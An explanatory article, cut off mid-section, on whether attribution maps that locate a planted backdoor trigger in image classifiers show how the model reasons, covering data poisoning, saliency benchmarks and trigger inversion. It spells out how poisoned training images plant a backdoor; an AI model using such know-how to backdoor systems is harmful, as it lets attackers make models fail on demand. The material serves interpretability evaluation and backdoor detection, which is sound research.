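# Does an explanation that recovers a backdoor trigger show how the model reasons?

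## What finding a trigger can and cannot tell us about a model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor may classify ordinary photographs as accurately as any other, but label any photograph with a small yellow square in the corner as a "tench" (a freshwater fish). Some researchers call such models "trojaned". Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker could use one to make a system fail on demand.

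Researchers also use backdoored models to test explanation methods, the techniques meant to show why a model gave a particular output. It is hard to check an explanation of a neural network's output on an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows for certain which pixels the network relied on. With a backdoored model, the experimenter chose the trigger that causes the output and knows its shape and position. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, therefore treated the trigger as the correct answer and checked whether explanations pointed to it.

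Passing such a test may be good evidence that a method reveals how the model works. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as "pointing to the trigger" and on how much we can infer about the trained model from having planted a backdoor.

### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual technique is data poisoning. The attacker takes some of the training images and stamps the trigger on each of them:

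x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original image, t is an image of the trigger pattern, and the mask m is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The trigger replaces the original pixel where m is 1, the original stays where m is 0, and the two blend for values in between. For a solid square of 20 by 20 pixels, m is 1 at those 400 positions and 0 everywhere else. The attacker then changes the label of x' from the correct one to the target label, which is the output the backdoor should produce, and mixes the poisoned images with clean ones. The model is trained on this mix in the usual way.

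A backdoor has been planted successfully if the attack success rate is high and accuracy on clean images stays about where it was. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target label.

Both numbers are measured on inputs that contain the whole trigger or none of it, and the training data contains only such inputs too. Nothing in the procedure determines what the model should do with half a square, or whether it should respond to the square's colour, its edges or one of its corners. Many rules would give the target label for the full trigger and leave the labels of clean images unchanged, and they all fit the data equally well. Knowing which pattern was added to the data doesn't tell the experimenter which of these rules the model learned, and an explanation is supposed to help with that.

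### How attribution methods score an input

Most of the methods researchers have tested on backdoored image classifiers produce attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each part of an input contributed to the output. An attribution map displays these scores as a picture. The methods differ in how they calculate the scores.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a label would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but computes them for the last convolutional layer. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid showing how strongly some visual pattern appears in each region of the image. Grad-CAM weights the grids by their gradients, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which is why its maps look blurred.

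Occlusion works from outside the model. It slides a blank patch over the image and records how far the score falls at each position. LIME switches off random groups of adjacent pixels, fits a small linear model to the resulting scores, and uses that model's weights as the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes switching off a group as replacing it with an average of its neighbours.

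Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. Consider an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their method starts from a baseline b (for images, usually a black picture), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

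IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the input. The method adds them to the baseline one after another, notes how much the score changes when each one joins, and averages over all possible orders. With v(S) for the score when only the parts in S are present, the formula for two parts is

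φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

and φ₂ is its mirror image. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, the best-known version, estimates these values for models with many inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a property called completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline.

All of these methods require choosing whether to make a small change or a large one, whether to compare against a black image or an average one, and whether to change one part at a time or many. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such choices and conclude that no attribution method avoids them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because explanations disagree this much,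 it is attractive to have a known correct answer, such as a trigger, to check them against.

### Three claims that one map can support

Suppose an attribution map highlights the yellow square. Someone might conclude that the map marks where the planted trigger lies (a location claim), or that removing or adding the square changes the model's output (a dependence claim). The most ambitious conclusion is that the map shows the internal steps that lead from the square to the word "tench" (a mechanism claim).

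These need different evidence. Checking location only requires comparing the map with the mask m. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. Checking dependence requires running the model on altered inputs, and identifying a mechanism requires examining what happens inside the model between input and output.

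A map can mark the right location for reasons that have little to do with the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark lay over 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it lay over half of each, and in the third it was absent. The networks trained under the first condition did use the watermark. Their AUROC (a measure of classification on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 on pictures with the same watermark frequencies to 0.79 when the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs.

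Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution settings, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in importance, depending on the method and the groups compared. Its role in training, as a clue or a distraction, explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

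Backdoor triggers are often bright, sharp-edged shapes, so the same worry applies to them, though perhaps not fully. A trigger that always appears with the target label is a much stronger clue than a watermark on 80% of one class and 20% of the other, and a model's stronger dependence on it might show up more clearly in the maps. The networks in the second group may also have used the watermark, if only to discount it. Still, an edge detector would achieve about the same high IoU on a conspicuous trigger, and a test that doesn't include this comparison can't rule out that the maps are just highlighting edges.

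Evidence of dependence likewise does not establish a mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are, from lowest to highest, associations, the effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened in one particular case. The paper uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers change some internal activations and refusals become more frequent, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model could produce the same effect.

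Published work often skips this distinction, which Lin and Liu (2026) summarize in *Position* as "Validation is not identification." They audited ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal computations, and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim. A second audit, of 30 papers with two human coders, had broadly similar results, although the exact counts shifted with the coding rules.

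### What makes an explanation faithful

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful when it reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, for instance for a judge reading a risk score.

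They also advise against judging faithfulness by answers that humans supply, because such answers reflect what people think the model *should* do. A planted trigger is partly such an answer. It is better than a box that a volunteer draws around a dog, because a high attack success rate proves that the model responds to something in the triggered images. But the trigger's exact outline is still only what the experimenter expects the model to have picked up.

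According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the literature relies on what they call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. They report the assumption without endorsing it. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because they think counterexamples are so easy to find that no method will ever meet a strict standard.

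*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that can be checked numerically. It has two conditions, both relative to a stated set of interventions, such as deleting a word or covering a patch. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under those interventions. A gradient can fail this condition because the effect of a tiny change to the input need not match the effect of removing part of it. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise the change in output may only show how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Occlusion can fail this condition because blank patches may look like nothing in the training set.

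### Two trigger pixels and four models

A small example shows how much these ideas can differ. Suppose the trigger is two pixels, t1 and t2, which are both 1 in poisoned images and both 0 in clean images. Four models each compute a score for the target label and predict that label when the score is above 4.

| Model | Score for the target label | Clean (0,0) | Full trigger (1,1) | First half (1,0) | Second half (0,1) | Shapley values for the full trigger | Fall in score on removing t1; on removing t2 |
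|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10·t1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| B | 5·t1 + 5·t2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| C | 10·t1·t2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | (5, 5) | (10, 10) |
| D | 10·max(t1, t2) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

All four models give every clean training image a score of 0 and every poisoned one a score of 10, so they all have a perfect attack success rate and can't be told apart on the training data. But they compute the score by different rules. Model A uses only one of the two pixels, B adds the two, C requires both ("and"), and D requires at least one ("or").

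With the all-zero image as the baseline, the Shapley values of t1 and t2 are (5, 5) in all three models, so the same map fits an additive rule (model B), an "and" (model C) and an "or" (model D). The value for t1 is the average of how much it raises the score when added before t2 and when added after it. In model B, t1 adds 5 in either order. In model C, it adds nothing when it comes first and 10 when it comes second. In model D, it adds 10 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, because t2 has already raised the score to 10. The average is 5 in each model, and by symmetry t2 has the same value.

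These Shapley values are exact, so a better estimate would not help. By design, these methods satisfy both completeness, which requires the two scores to add up to 10, and symmetry, which requires equal scores for two pixels that play interchangeable roles. Together, these properties require the scores to be (5, 5).

Integrated gradients also gives (5, 5) for model C, because the gradient for t1 is 10·t2, which rises steadily from 0 to 10 along the path and averages 5. For model D, the straight path follows the line where the two pixels are equal, and the gradient of the maximum is undefined there. Software that splits ties evenly returns (5, 5), while software that always picks the first pixel returns (10, 0), the same map as for model A.

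If LIME weights the four possible inputs equally, it also gives each pixel a slope of 5 in B, C and D. The three fits differ only in the constant term (0 for B, −2.5 for C and 2.5 for D), which an attribution map does not show.

Removing one pixel at a time does better. It gives (10, 0), (5, 5), (10, 10) and (0, 0), a different result for each model. The two pixels together cause model D's entire output, but either one is enough on its own, so removing just one changes nothing. Someone who saw (0, 0) might wrongly conclude that neither pixel matters.

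Removing pixels one at a time also stops being enough when the trigger is larger. Suppose the trigger has three pixels, and compare a rule that needs at least one of them with a rule that needs at least two. Both rules still activate the backdoor after any single pixel is removed, so single removals give (0, 0, 0) for both. Distinguishing the rules requires removing pixels in combination, and a square of 400 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

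Each map is scored by its IoU with the planted trigger, pixels t1 and t2. Model A's map marks only t1, so the overlap is one pixel, the union is two, and the IoU is 0.5. The maps for B, C and D mark both pixels and score 1. A is the only model that relies on a single pixel, and its map gets the lowest score even though it is exactly right that A ignores t2. The experimenter planted two pixels, but a model could fit the training data using only one.

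The definition of Madsen and colleagues gives a different ranking. If we remove the whole trigger, every map correctly predicts a fall of 10, so all four explanations pass on agreement. If we remove one pixel, the map (5, 5) predicts a fall of 5. The actual fall is 5 for B, 10 for C and 0 for D, so with any tolerance below 5, the map is faithful to B but not to C or D.

An image without the trigger is an ordinary clean image, of the kind the model was trained on, but no image in the training data contains half a trigger. A strict reading of validity therefore excludes the interventions that distinguish the four models. For some purposes that would be a good reason to distrust those interventions. It is a weaker reason here, because a camera could capture a half-covered trigger, and the model's response to it matters to anyone defending against the backdoor.

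Feeding in half the trigger is the most direct way to learn about the rule. The input (1, 0) scores 10, 5, 0 and 10 in models A to D. Only C falls below the threshold of 4, so the predicted label alone distinguishes C from the rest. The other half, (0, 1), scores 0, 5, 0 and 10, which separates A from B and D. B and D predict the target label for either half and differ only in the size of the score. For them, each half is an alternative trigger that works even though nobody planted it. Partial triggers also matter in practice in trained networks. Lin and colleagues illustrate that restoring only part of the trigger region can be enough to undo the misclassification.

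Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, there are always pairs of models that have the same attribution for a feature but behave quite differently when that feature changes. A user who must decide from the attribution alone whether the output is sensitive to a feature cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess.

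The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and training may rarely produce that case. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found such failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Their remedy, which worked on the four models above, is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model repeatedly about that.

Even querying a model on every possible input would not determine its mechanism. For pixels that are either 0 or 1, model D's rule gives the same results as 10·(t1 + t2 − t1·t2). One network might compare the two pixels and keep the larger, while another adds them and subtracts their product. Their outputs would be identical on all such inputs, so no query could tell them apart. Under the strict form of the model assumption, they would count as one reasoning process.

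Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical attributions to two networks whose outputs match on all inputs. They reasonably argue that credit for an output should not depend on how training happened to arrange the weights. But a method with this property cannot support a claim about a network's internal steps. At the end of their paper, they acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

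### Predicting the label and being used by the model

A model with a working backdoor does not necessarily use the whole trigger, even when the trigger predicts the target label in the training data. In Model A's training data, t2 predicts the target label perfectly, but the model never uses t2.

Some versions of the Shapley calculation would hide this, because the result depends on how they treat absent features. Of the two common versions, the interventional one, used in the table above, replaces an absent feature with a baseline value whatever the other features are. The observational one averages the model's output over inputs that share the features that are present. In the poisoned training set, t1 is 1 whenever t2 is 1, so the average score given t2 = 1 alone is already 10. If a tenth of the images carry the trigger, the average score over all images is 1, and the observational values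 are (4.5, 4.5) for all four models. Model A's map then also covers the pixel that the model ignores, which raises its IoU from 0.5 to 1.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index still had a nonzero observational value, because it correlates with the features that the model did use, while its interventional value was zero.

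Chen and colleagues defend both versions, each for a different purpose. In their simulation of a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40, which is what a biologist would want. The interventional ranking did far better at identifying which changes would most reduce a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. A backdoor is a property of one particular model, so the interventional version is appropriate for asking what that model depends on, even though it has to run the model on odd inputs such as half a trigger.

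The reverse case is stranger. A model can depend on a feature that has no correlation with the label at all. Let y be the label, either 1 or −1, and let d be random noise that is independent of it. The model receives two inputs:

x1 = y + d  
x2 = d

The second input, x2, is pure noise, so guessing the label from it alone is no better than tossing a coin. But x1 − x2 = y, so a model that subtracts x2 from x1 is always right. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it cancels noise in another variable. If y is −1 and d is 3, then x1 is 2, x2 is 3, and the model correctly outputs −1. Setting x2 to zero changes the output to 2, which has the wrong sign. Shapley values from a zero baseline are 2 for x1 and −3 for x2, so the input that carries no information about the label on its own gets the score with the larger magnitude.

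*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how a range of methods handle a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2. The best linear classifier weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to −c·s1/s2, so the suppressor has a nonzero weight whenever c is not zero. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP then all give it importance, as does the removal test that many researchers use to measure faithfulness.

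Wilming and colleagues regard this as a fault, because on their definition a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that someone who sees a highlighted feature cannot tell whether it is a misleading clue in the data or a harmless feature that cancels noise. This objection is fair when someone reads a map as information about the data. But a high score for x2 is correct as a claim about what the model depends on, because the model gives wrong answers without x2.

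A few of the methods in their analysis give the suppressor exactly zero. One of them scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for the suppressor even though the model uses it. Applied to model A, the same method would credit t2, which the model does not use, because t2 rises and falls with t1 in the training data.

Suppressors can also arise in backdoored models, at least when the trigger is translucent. Suppose the attacker blends in a single white pixel (brightness 1) with m = 0.5. On a dark background of brightness 0.2, the stamped pixel has brightness 0.6, the same as that pixel in a clean image with a background of 0.6. That pixel alone cannot distinguish the two images, but the pixel next to it can, since its brightness is 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. A model that detects the trigger by contrast therefore needs the neighbouring pixel, even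 if that pixel's brightness is unrelated to the label. An attribution map that marked both pixels would describe the model correctly, but its IoU with the planted trigger would be 0.5.

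## The first test: saliency maps on 36 backdoored image classifiers

Lin and colleagues used backdoors to compare seven explanation methods on 36 image classifiers. They call the resulting attribution maps saliency maps. Researchers designing later benchmarks have mostly built on this study or disputed it, so its reasoning now matters more than its scores.

### Why a planted trigger looks like ground truth

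One alternative to this test is to ask people whether a saliency map looks right, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every picture of a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to classify by the cross, and a user will reject a map that highlights the cross even though the map is correct.

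Another option is to delete the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how far accuracy falls. But a picture with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, with a constant value. The accuracy of a network called ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the modified pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information. Retraining solves that problem but takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to generate 540 modified datasets and repeat each training run five times. Retraining also produces a different network from the one whose explanations they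 wanted to check.

A backdoor avoids these difficulties. If the experimenter stamps the trigger on a photograph of a harvester that the model classifies correctly, the model outputs "tench" instead. The two pictures differ only in the stamped pixels, so those pixels caused the change. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a tench looks like. The experimenter can also undo any part of the trigger by restoring the original pixels, so there is no need for blank patches. The experimenter needs to train the backdoored models only once and can then use them to test any number of methods.

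Researchers still use this reasoning. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) applies it to methods that trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. The paper adds 3×3 patterns to 1% of the training images, so that the relevant examples are "known by construction".

This is a strong causal argument about the trigger as a whole, but not about its individual pixels or the rest of the picture.

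### The models, triggers and methods

Lin and colleagues took three networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) and poisoned them by further training. Eighteen of the resulting models have a single target label. Their trigger is a grey square that is 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and sits either in the bottom right corner or at a random position, which makes six versions of each network.

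The other 18 have eight target labels each, with a separate trigger for each label. The eight triggers differ in colour, shape or texture, and again appear either in the corner or at random positions. The paper gives their size as 20×20 in its results, but its sample pictures show them at 60×60.

Most of the backdoors worked well. The attack success rate was at least 99% on every single-target ResNet-50 model, and the lowest rate for any single-target model was 82%, on AlexNet. With eight targets, the rate was sometimes much lower, down to 36% for AlexNet with shapes in the corner. For each model, the researchers drew 100 test photographs and kept those that the model classified correctly without the trigger and misclassified with it.

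They tested the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME, plus three further methods:

- **Guided backpropagation** is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives sharper maps.
- **Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so a pixel scores highly only if it does so in both.
- **Feature ablation** divides the picture into a grid of blocks and alters one block at a time.

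### How a map becomes a score

Lin and colleagues needed to compare attribution maps, which have a value for every pixel, with triggers, which have sharp outlines. They ran an edge detector over each map and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the edges it found. They scored this rectangle in three ways.

The first score is the IoU of the rectangle and a box around the planted trigger. It tests the location claim.

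The second is the recovering rate. Inside the rectangle, the researchers put back the pixels of the original photograph, and they counted the share of pictures for which the model returned to the correct label:

recovering rate = (number of restored pictures with the correct label) / (number of pictures)

They added this score because they had noticed that a model "may not rely on the whole trigger area". It tests a dependence claim.

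The third is the recovering difference, which is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the restoration:

recovering difference = ‖x − x̂‖₀ / ‖x‖₀

Here x is the original photograph, x̂ is the restored one, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. Lower values are better. This score has a similar name to the recovering rate, but it tests location again, because it measures how much of the trigger the rectangle missed and does not use the model's output on x̂. None of the scores tests a mechanism claim.

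The stamped picture and the original are identical outside the trigger, so restoring pixels there changes nothing. Both recovering scores therefore depend only on which part of the trigger lies inside the rectangle, and extra area doesn't worsen either one. A rectangle around the entire picture would get a perfect recovering rate of 1 and a perfect recovering difference of 0. For a picture of the usual 224×224 pixels, its IoU with a 20×20 trigger would be 0.008.

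Other measures have similar flaws. Domeniconi and colleagues made a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. This uninformative map did about as well as real methods on Average Drop, a popular measure of how much confidence a model loses when only the highlighted parts of an image stay visible.

In the first version of the study, from 2020, Lin and colleagues also argue that restoration avoids unfamiliar inputs, because they trained the models on both original and triggered pictures. That is true when the rectangle covers all of the trigger or none of it, but a picture with half a trigger left is as unlike the training data as it was in the two-pixel example.

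### What the scores were

These scores are mainly of historical interest, because Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) later changed the scoring rules and got a very different ranking in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*. Each figure below is a mean over the 18 models in a group, calculated from Lin and colleagues' published results.

| Method | IoU, one target | IoU, eight targets | Recovering rate, one target | Recovering rate, eight targets |
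|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The study's main conclusion is that LIME was the only one of the seven methods to uncover the whole trigger. LIME does have the best recovering rates. On 10 of the 18 models with eight targets, restoring its rectangle brought back the correct label for every picture. Lin and colleagues also report that its rectangle often matched the trigger exactly.

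Yet LIME's mean IoU was at most 0.70 on every model, and it was between 0.13 and 0.18 for triggers that differed in shape. For those triggers, its rectangles probably contained the trigger and a lot of background. With the 60×60 squares, its recovering rate was only 0.60 to 0.81. So "uncovered the whole trigger" is a fair description for small triggers if it means that the trigger was somewhere inside the rectangle.

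Some of the differences between methods reflect the trigger's position more than the model. Occlusion moves its patch in fixed steps and feature ablation uses a fixed grid, so both do better when the trigger happens to line up with those steps or grid cells. For a 60×60 square trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's IoU was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.10 when it was at random positions.

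A few scores also seem to be based on very few pictures. For randomly placed shapes on VGG-16, all seven recovering rates are multiples of a quarter (0.25, 0.75 or 1.00), as would happen if only four pictures had passed the selection. On ResNet-50, the corresponding rates are all multiples of a seventh.

Lin and colleagues also report no baseline to compare their scores with, such as a random ranking or a simple edge filter, so the earlier worry about edge detection applies to those scores. Hooker and colleagues included both among their 18 estimators, and found that the basic methods they tested, including the gradient and guided backpropagation, did no better than the random ranking.

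### Grad-CAM and the 20×20 square

A method can rank lowest on one score and highest on another for the same model. For the 20×20 corner trigger on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU of the seven methods (0.16) and the highest recovering rate (1.00). Guided Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.62 and a recovering rate of 0.82.

An oversized rectangle would explain this. If it contains the whole trigger, the overlap is the trigger's 400 pixels and the union is the rectangle, so an IoU of 0.16 means the rectangle's area is 400 / 0.16 = 2,500 pixels, or 50×50. Restoring that area removes the trigger, and the model returns to the correct label every time.

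Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes such a rectangle likely. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the last layer typically gives a grid of 7×7 or 14×14 cells for a 224×224 picture. ResNet-50's grid is 7×7, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. Even a map that marked only the correct cell would have an IoU of 400 / 1,024 = 0.39, and enlarging the grid to fit the picture blurs the cell further.

A rectangle smaller than the trigger could produce the same IoU. An 8×8-pixel rectangle inside the trigger covers 64 of its 400 pixels, which also gives 0.16, and the recovering rate could still be 1.00 if the model needed those 64 pixels. The recovering difference should distinguish the two cases, since it would be 0 for the large rectangle and about 0.007 for the small one, but the study reports it only as averages and in charts. Grad-CAM's average on the single-target ResNet-50 models was 0.01. Lin and colleagues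 consider this low and attribute it to the rectangle covering the entire trigger.

The average recovering difference of 0.01 suggests that Grad-CAM's rectangles covered most of the trigger area on these models, with perhaps a quarter of it left over. Leaving every trigger fully in place would give an average of 0.037 over the three trigger sizes. But the average doesn't show what happened with the smallest trigger. A 20×20 trigger takes up only 0.8% of the picture, so leaving all of it in place would give a difference of 0.008, which also rounds to 0.01.

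The other IoU scores are better evidence. If the rectangle always contains the trigger, the IoU of 0.59 for the 40×40 corner square implies a rectangle about 52 pixels wide. At random positions, the same calculation gives 49 pixels for the 20×20 square and 50 for the 40×40 one. A coarse grid would produce rectangles that stay about 50 pixels wide while the trigger doubles in width. The pattern does not hold for the 60×60 square at random positions, where the recovering rate drops to 0.47 and the rectangles presumably miss part of the trigger.

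On VGG-16, Grad-CAM made the opposite error but had nearly the same IoU. For the 40×40 corner square, its IoU was 0.17 and its recovering rate 0.13. Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM marked only a small region inside the trigger, and that restoring this region usually left the picture misclassified. Someone with only the IoU scores would think Grad-CAM had failed in the same way on both networks.

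### What the test has to assume

The trigger's outline is the correct answer only if the model uses the whole trigger, and model A in the two-pixel example did not.

The study's pictures are evidence against this assumption. In one AlexNet example with a small trigger, the rectangle matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the thin sliver of the trigger outside it was enough to keep the picture misclassified, much as either pixel was in model D. The recovering rate was meant to allow for models that use only part of the trigger, but the IoU cannot, and Ya and colleagues later showed that the problem is widespread.

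The test also assumes that the model uses only the trigger, because it counts every highlighted pixel outside the trigger as a mistake. In the harvester example, one map highlighted the hay instead of the square, which Lin and colleagues call very misleading. They are probably right, but the hay was in both pictures, so comparing the pictures shows only what the square added, not whether the hay also raised the score for "tench".

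The recovering rate can't settle this either, because restoring the hay means replacing pixels with identical ones. Settling it would require altering the hay while leaving the square in place. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues base a full benchmark on pixel restoration. They also object that the 2020 test cannot guarantee that the trigger alone caused the changed prediction.

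The second assumption is probably closer to the truth than the first. The grey squares worked on at least 82% of test pictures for every single-target model, and on more than 97% for most of them, so the backdoor can't require any particular background. But the background may still shift the target label's score, which attribution methods explain, without changing the predicted label.

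## When other patterns activate the same backdoor

Ya and colleagues doubted the 2020 test partly because some of its scoring choices seemed arbitrary to them. The test also treats the planted trigger's outline as the only correct answer, which makes sense only if no other pattern activates the backdoor. They changed the scoring, then looked for other patterns, and finally trained models in which such patterns should be rare.

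### How LIME went from joint last to first

They trained eight backdoored ResNet-18 networks. Four classified 32×32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and four classified German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. The trigger was a 3×3 white square or a small compass-like shape, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. They then scored the seven explanation methods that Lin and colleagues had tested, once under the old rules and once under new ones.

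Lin and colleagues had taken absolute values for some methods but not for others, so a pixel that strongly lowered the target label's score could count as important in one map and unimportant in another. Ya and colleagues took absolute values throughout. They also stopped using a fixed threshold to select pixels and instead selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there are pixels in the trigger. They compared these pixels with the trigger directly instead of drawing a rectangle around them. They think replacing the threshold mattered most.

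On CIFAR-10, LIME's average rank went from 6.25 out of 7 to 1.00, although the method was the same. For the square in the corner, its mean IoU rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Any rectangle containing the trigger would have scored at least 9 / 1,024 = 0.009, the score for a rectangle around the entire picture, so for most pictures the old procedure's rectangle can't have contained the trigger. Yet LIME's nine highest-scoring pixels were nearly always the right ones. If two regions of M pixels share k of them, the IoU is k / (2M − k), so missing one pixel out of nine lowers it to 8 / 10 = 0.8. For the mean to reach 0.979, LIME must have matched all nine pixels on at least 89% of the pictures. The plain gradient's 0.212 corresponds to about three pixels out of nine.

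Fixing M gives every method the trigger's size, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't know. This doesn't explain LIME's success, because LIME also came first with a standard automatic threshold. But if a model uses only four of the nine pixels, a fixed M still selects five more, and a correct map loses points if any of those fall outside the square.

The treatment of negative scores can also distort other tests. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the retraining test in which Hooker and colleagues had found basic attribution methods no better than a random ranking. Removing pixels from the highest score downwards leaves those with strongly negative scores, which often show part of the object, so the retrained network can learn from them. When Cai and colleagues instead removed the 90% of pixels with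 the largest absolute values, using integrated gradients, accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal, so at least part of the apparent failure came from the test.

Grad-CAM did worst under the new rules, with a mean IoU of at most 0.012 on any model. Yet *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), by some of the same researchers, reports that Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the trigger in models with the same kind of backdoor. Both findings can be right because Grad-CAM's maps are blurred, so a bright area may cover the square while its nine brightest pixels lie just beside it.

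### Trigger inversion

To look for other patterns, Ya and colleagues used trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that makes a model give a chosen label. Their version comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, who designed it to detect backdoors. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a mask m' and a pattern t' to minimize, over many clean pictures x,

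L(f((1 − m')·x + m'·t'), y_t) + λ·|m'|

Here f is the model, y_t is the target label, and L is the classification loss, which is small when the model confidently gives y_t. The mask size |m'| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask.

Wang and colleagues run this search for every label. A backdoor is a shortcut to its target label, so the target label should need a much smaller mask than the others. This was true in all six of their backdoored models, and none of the matching clean models had a label with such an unusually small mask.

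The recovered patterns weren't exact copies of the planted triggers. In one face-recognition model, the planted square had 576 pixels, but the recovered mask had a size of only 171. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty also removes pixels that add little.

In four of the six models, the recovered pattern was at least in the right place. The other two models had triggers designed to excite particular internal neurons. In those models, the recovered pattern appeared elsewhere in the picture and was smaller than the planted trigger, by about 6 times in one and 11 times in the other. It activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor, but only about half as strongly as the planted trigger did. So even a pattern in the wrong place can work partly through the same neurons.

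This kind of search can find only fixed patterns. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that it misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

### A thousand searches from random starts

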